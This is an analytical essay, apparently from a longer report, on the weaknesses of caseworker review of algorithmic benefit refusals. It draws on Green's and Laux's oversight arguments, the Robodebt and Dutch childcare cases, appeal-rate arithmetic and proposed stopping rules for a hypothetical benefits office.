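A caseworker who caught every seeded error could still confirm hundreds of refusals that should never have gone out. She sees one applicant's file at a time, and some failures show up only across many files. Others come from the rule she is applying, so reading the file more carefully won't reveal them.

### What one file cannot reveal

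Suppose the model starts misreading one employer's payslips and wrongly refuses 12 of its workers a month. Each of the four caseworkers would see about three of these refusals among 250 files. Together they might correct seven, but each would probably take the mistakes for isolated slips. Anyone who sorted the month's overrides by employer would find the fault in minutes. Discrimination is even harder for a caseworker to spot, because a refusal can look reasonable by itself even if the model refuses people like the applicant twice as often as others with the same income.

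The model and the staff can also share a mistake. Suppose the office has wrongly counted a disability supplement as income for years. The model learned this from the office's past decisions, the caseworkers believe it is the rule, and the person who prepares the seeded cases marks the resulting refusals as correct. Caseworkers could then score 100% on those cases, and a blind second reviewer would agree with them. Only someone who learned the rules elsewhere, such as a welfare adviser or a tribunal member, is likely to object.

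The office's policy may itself be unlawful. If the law requires monthly assessment but managers have the model use a yearly average, a caseworker can confirm that the average was calculated correctly and still miss that using it was unlawful.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote in *Humanwashing*, gave the fullest argument against relying on reviewers as the main safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), which appeared in a law journal the following year, surveys 41 policy documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial American risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that a person must keep discretion, and seven that human involvement must be meaningful. Green's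 criticism covers only a person's judgment of a particular output, not audits or public task forces.

Green first objects that people can't do what these policies call for. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Giving the reviewer real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. The documents that ask for meaningful involvement suggest that reviewers should have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that judges already have this authority and often use it badly, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice, and that people give extra weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises.

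Green's other objection is that belief in oversight leads people to accept flawed systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court was worried about errors and due process, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with both. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that is not allowed to change any is useless. He concludes that if an agency trusts an algorithm only when people override it often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

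Oversight also shifts blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, although the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to use or supply the technology. Some uses of facial recognition would be unjust even if reviewers caught every false match, and good review would make it harder to argue against those uses.

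Green supports his claim about legitimacy with examples, and nobody has counted the agencies that would have abandoned a system if they couldn't have promised human review. But the employers the ICO interviewed show how easily an organisation can wrongly believe that its managers are making the decisions.

### Making the agency prove its case

Green proposes that an agency justify a system in writing before using it. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted. A decision that needs little discretion could be mostly automated if the algorithm is trustworthy. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If only one of these is true, people should also decide alone, unless research shows that the algorithm helps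 them.

The agency would have to test people working with the algorithm, first members of the public and then practitioners, and have a plan for monitoring them after adoption. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the proposal. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want and get the city council's approval.

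One reply is that individual review sometimes works. Green himself mentions the evaluation in Allegheny County, where call workers overrode many of the tool's errors. This is evidence against a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it is a weaker objection to Green's proposal, which would let an agency rely on its reviewers once it had shown that they help.

However, the burden of proof can delay a system that would reduce errors. Suppose caseworkers deciding alone would wrongly refuse 50 people and wrongly grant the benefit to 65 in the same 1,000 applications. Reviewing the 200 least certain refusals would leave 58 errors instead of 115, so a year's wait for approval would mean nearly 700 avoidable errors. Green notes that rejecting an algorithm needn't mean leaving everything else unchanged, but he still favours by default an existing process that may never have passed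 a similar test. The delay is a bigger problem than the work of testing. The neighbouring town's silent run and rehearsal took about 103 hours, less than one month of review takes.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, sees much merit in Green's demand for evidence where there is an agreed benchmark, such as deaths and injuries, but argues that it is harder to prove that reviewers protect fundamental rights, because people disagree about what a good result would be. The benefits office can count refusals that break the income rules, but no experiment can settle whether it is fair to assess seasonal workers one month at a time. Laux warns that written justifications could create an illusion of certainty about such questions.

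### Designing for distrust

Laux's own approach is to assume that reviewers will sometimes fail and to design institutions accordingly. He takes the idea of institutionalised distrust from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies partly because elections, courts and divided powers assume that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. Laux applies this both to first-degree overseers, who can affect the original decision, and to second-degree overseers, who audit it or hear appeals afterwards. Either kind may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He proposes six principles, which the benefits office could apply as follows:

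- **Justification:** the office tests whether its caseworkers and auditors can do their jobs.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that none depends on pleasing the office to get more work.
- **Collective decisions:** a panel, not one manager, decides whether to restart a suspended model.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** each overseer has defined powers, and somebody else can check how they use them.
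- **Justiciability and accountability:** applicants can appeal or go to court.
- **Transparency:** the office publishes its test results and makes clear whether a person really weighed each refusal.

These principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after two years takes their knowledge of the model with them. Groups can amplify their members' mistakes, and Laux thinks two people are almost always too few to gain much accuracy by pooling their judgments. A rule that two caseworkers must agree may therefore protect better against corruption than against error. The principles come from democratic theory, and Laux offers no experiment showing that they reduce wrong decisions.

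### Three layers in the benefits office

The framework by Gaube and colleagues is more specific about who should watch what. In each of its three layers, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, and they pass on any problem they can't fix themselves. In a hospital example, a radiologist corrects one report, while a clinical lead suspends the AI only for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor. A governance committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients.

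The benefits office might divide the work like this:

| Layer | Who watches | What they watch | What they can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Caseworkers | The applicant's file and the model's proposal | One refusal, or a batch of letters with the same apparent fault |
| Systemic | A data analyst and a senior caseworker | Overrides by reason, employer and group; seeded cases; successful appeals | Proposals for the affected kind of application |
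| Compliance | The office's lawyer and an outside auditor | The legal basis, tribunal rulings and staffing | All use of the model |

The analyst could find the misread payslips, and the lawyer could question the yearly average. Both might miss the mistake about the disability supplement, and that is a reason to choose an auditor who has never worked for the office.

Gaube and colleagues found that their documentation template helped clarify responsibilities in four fields, but they did not measure whether it prevented harm. The layers also offer little protection if everyone in them answers to a manager who needs the savings. The AI Act may not make up for this. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

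### Robodebt: a correct tribunal that the government ignored

Australia's Robodebt scheme used fixed rules, not machine learning, to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It compared the income they had reported each fortnight with an average calculated from their yearly income. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights in which she claimed benefits. The scheme would have averaged her income over all 26 fortnights, giving A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would have seemed to owe money. A reviewer who checked the calculation would have found no mistake.

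Several checks on the scheme existed. Bill Shorten, a minister in a later government, told parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that initial legal advice had found the scheme inconsistent with the legislation before its launch in 2015. He said the Administrative Appeals Tribunal then questioned income averaging in a series of decisions from 2016. Shorten was a political opponent of the governments that ran the scheme, but the royal commission also criticised it severely. *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), from the Australian financial regulator APRA, quotes the commission's preface, which describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The preface also says that the tribunal, the Ombudsman, the Information Commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal services did not hinder the scheme at all.

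The tribunal could correct the debt of a person who appealed, but the government went on averaging other people's incomes. Carney (2023) writes in *The Automated Welfare State* that the government "gamed" this kind of review and that the other accountability mechanisms were toothless. The commission recommended making sure that the department responds appropriately to tribunal decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

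IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) reports that a Federal Court ruling and a threatened class action led the Australian Government to close the scheme in 2020 and accept that it had been illegal. The government repaid A$746 million to 381,000 people. In its response to the commission, it agreed that other checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court ruling.

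Robodebt supports Green's demand for a published justification, since publication would have let outsiders challenge the legal argument before the first debt letter went out. It gives less support to his hope that democratic approval will prevent harm. The commission's preface describes public servants going to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings, and elected politicians who also wanted savings might well have approved the scheme.

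### The Dutch childcare benefits affair: courts that shared the mistake

The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to select childcare benefit applications for closer examination. An official reviewed the high-scoring applications but received no explanation for the scores. The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 to be unlawful and discriminatory.

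The model caused only part of the harm. Many families came under suspicion through investigations of childminding agencies, and officials then reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small gaps in the paperwork. Nouws (2026), in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, writes that false accusations of fraud pushed a large group of people into debt, with very little chance of redress.

The official's review was a weak check, because someone who doesn't know why an application is suspicious can't tell whether the suspicion is reasonable. Parents could also go to court, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families and called for compensation, but he could not force the authority to pay.

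Parents, a lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament kept attention on the matter. The court then changed its interpretation, a parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. In Australia the appeal body had recognised the mistake and the government continued anyway, whereas the Dutch judges had made the same mistake as the officials. A Dutch parent who appealed in time with good evidence could therefore still lose.

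### What appeals can and cannot show

Appeals are useful evidence because applicants know things that the office doesn't. If five people successfully appeal because the model misread the same form, the analyst should look for others who were refused for the same reason. Even a single appeal can cast doubt on many refusals. If a tribunal finds that the office may not average incomes, every refusal based on an average is in doubt, while a finding that the office misread a payslip settles only that applicant's case.

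A low number of appeals proves very little. If a is the share of wrongly refused applicants who appeal successfully, then

wrong refusals = successful appeals / a

The benefits office has 16 successful appeals a month. If 40% of its wrong refusals are overturned on appeal, it wrongly refuses 40 people a month, but if only 10% are overturned, it wrongly refuses 160. Carney reports that the tribunal corrected only 0.05% of Robodebt errors, or one in 2,000. At that rate, an office that wrongly refused 200 people a month would have one successful appeal every ten months.

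People have many reasons not to appeal. Green points out that many lack the means or knowledge to do so, and that a remedy can come too late to prevent the harm. Carney notes that the tribunal helped only those with the resources or social connections to pursue a case. To appeal, people also need to understand the decision. Community Legal Centres Australia complained after the royal commission that debt letters still said little about how a debt had arisen.

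To estimate a, the office could thoroughly check 100 randomly chosen refusals that nobody appealed against, telephoning applicants where necessary. About three would be wrong in the first office and about 20 in the neighbouring town. With 17 hours of checking, the office could therefore find a difference that barely shows in the two offices' appeal figures.

### Rules for stopping

A system is easiest to stop before anyone depends on it. Carney describes how the agency running Australia's disability insurance scheme abandoned Nadia, a chatbot, after a pilot because one wrong decision might disrupt somebody's life. Once a system is running, managers have spent the savings and staff have moved elsewhere. The benefits office should therefore agree on its stopping rules before the system starts. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, it will also require deployers to suspend a high-risk system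 if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

A sensible limit depends on what the office would do without the model. At the office's ratio of 2.7, caseworkers who decide alone and make 50 wrong refusals and 65 wrong grants do 200 units of harm. The model with full review currently does 153. With H for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate still at 5%, the two are equal when

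2.7 × 100 × (1 − H) + 45 = 200

which gives a hit rate of about 43%. Below that, applicants would be better off without the model. The limit rises if the model gets worse. If 15% of its proposed refusals were wrong, even a hit rate of 60% would not be enough.

The office also has to decide what to do when the result is uncertain. With 120 seeded errors a quarter, it can't rule out a hit rate below 43% if caseworkers catch 62 or fewer, and it can't show that the rate is below 43% unless they catch 41 or fewer. Green's burden of proof suggests suspending the model at 62 or fewer. If the true hit rate were still 60%, this rule would suspend the model unnecessarily in about 4% of quarters. If the true rate had fallen to 40%, the rule would almost always detect the decline, whereas suspending only at 41 or fewer would catch it in about one in nine quarters. The stricter rule is better here because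 a missed decline harms families, while a needless suspension mainly costs money.

| Finding | What stops | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| The same fault in three files in a week | Refusal letters of that kind, until the analyst has checked them | Any caseworker |
| 62 or fewer of 120 seeded errors caught in a quarter | All proposals to refuse | The senior manager, within five working days |
| A thorough check finds that 15% or more of proposed refusals are wrong | All proposals to refuse | The senior manager, within five working days |
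| Average review time below ten minutes over a month | Refusals beyond the number that staff can review at ten minutes each | The manager responsible for staffing, at once |
| A court or tribunal finds the rule behind a refusal unlawful, or the office's lawyer advises that it is | Every refusal that depends on the rule | The lawyer, who must also inform the outside auditor |

If the responsible person fails to act, the outside auditor should have the power to suspend the model. Otherwise the rules depend on managers who may lose savings by following them. A panel that includes someone from outside the office should decide whether to restart the model, after a new test or a legal opinion.

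Some bad results don't justify stopping the model. The caseworkers who corrected fewer errors for applicants born abroad might be just as suspicious of those applicants without the model. Before suspending it, the office should have them decide matched fictional files with no proposal on the screen. If the gap remains, suspending the model would leave the bias in place.

The office also needs enough staff to cope with a suspension. Deciding 1,000 applications a month without the model, at 20 minutes each, takes 333 hours instead of 167, so the office needs about one more full-time caseworker. Without spare staff, suspending the model to stop wrong refusals would create a queue of people waiting for money. The office could reduce the harm by letting the model keep proposing grants and by making provisional payments where the law allows.

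A suspension protects only people whose applications are still open. When the office finds a fault, it also has to search its records for everyone it refused for the same reason and reopen their cases, whether or not they appealed.
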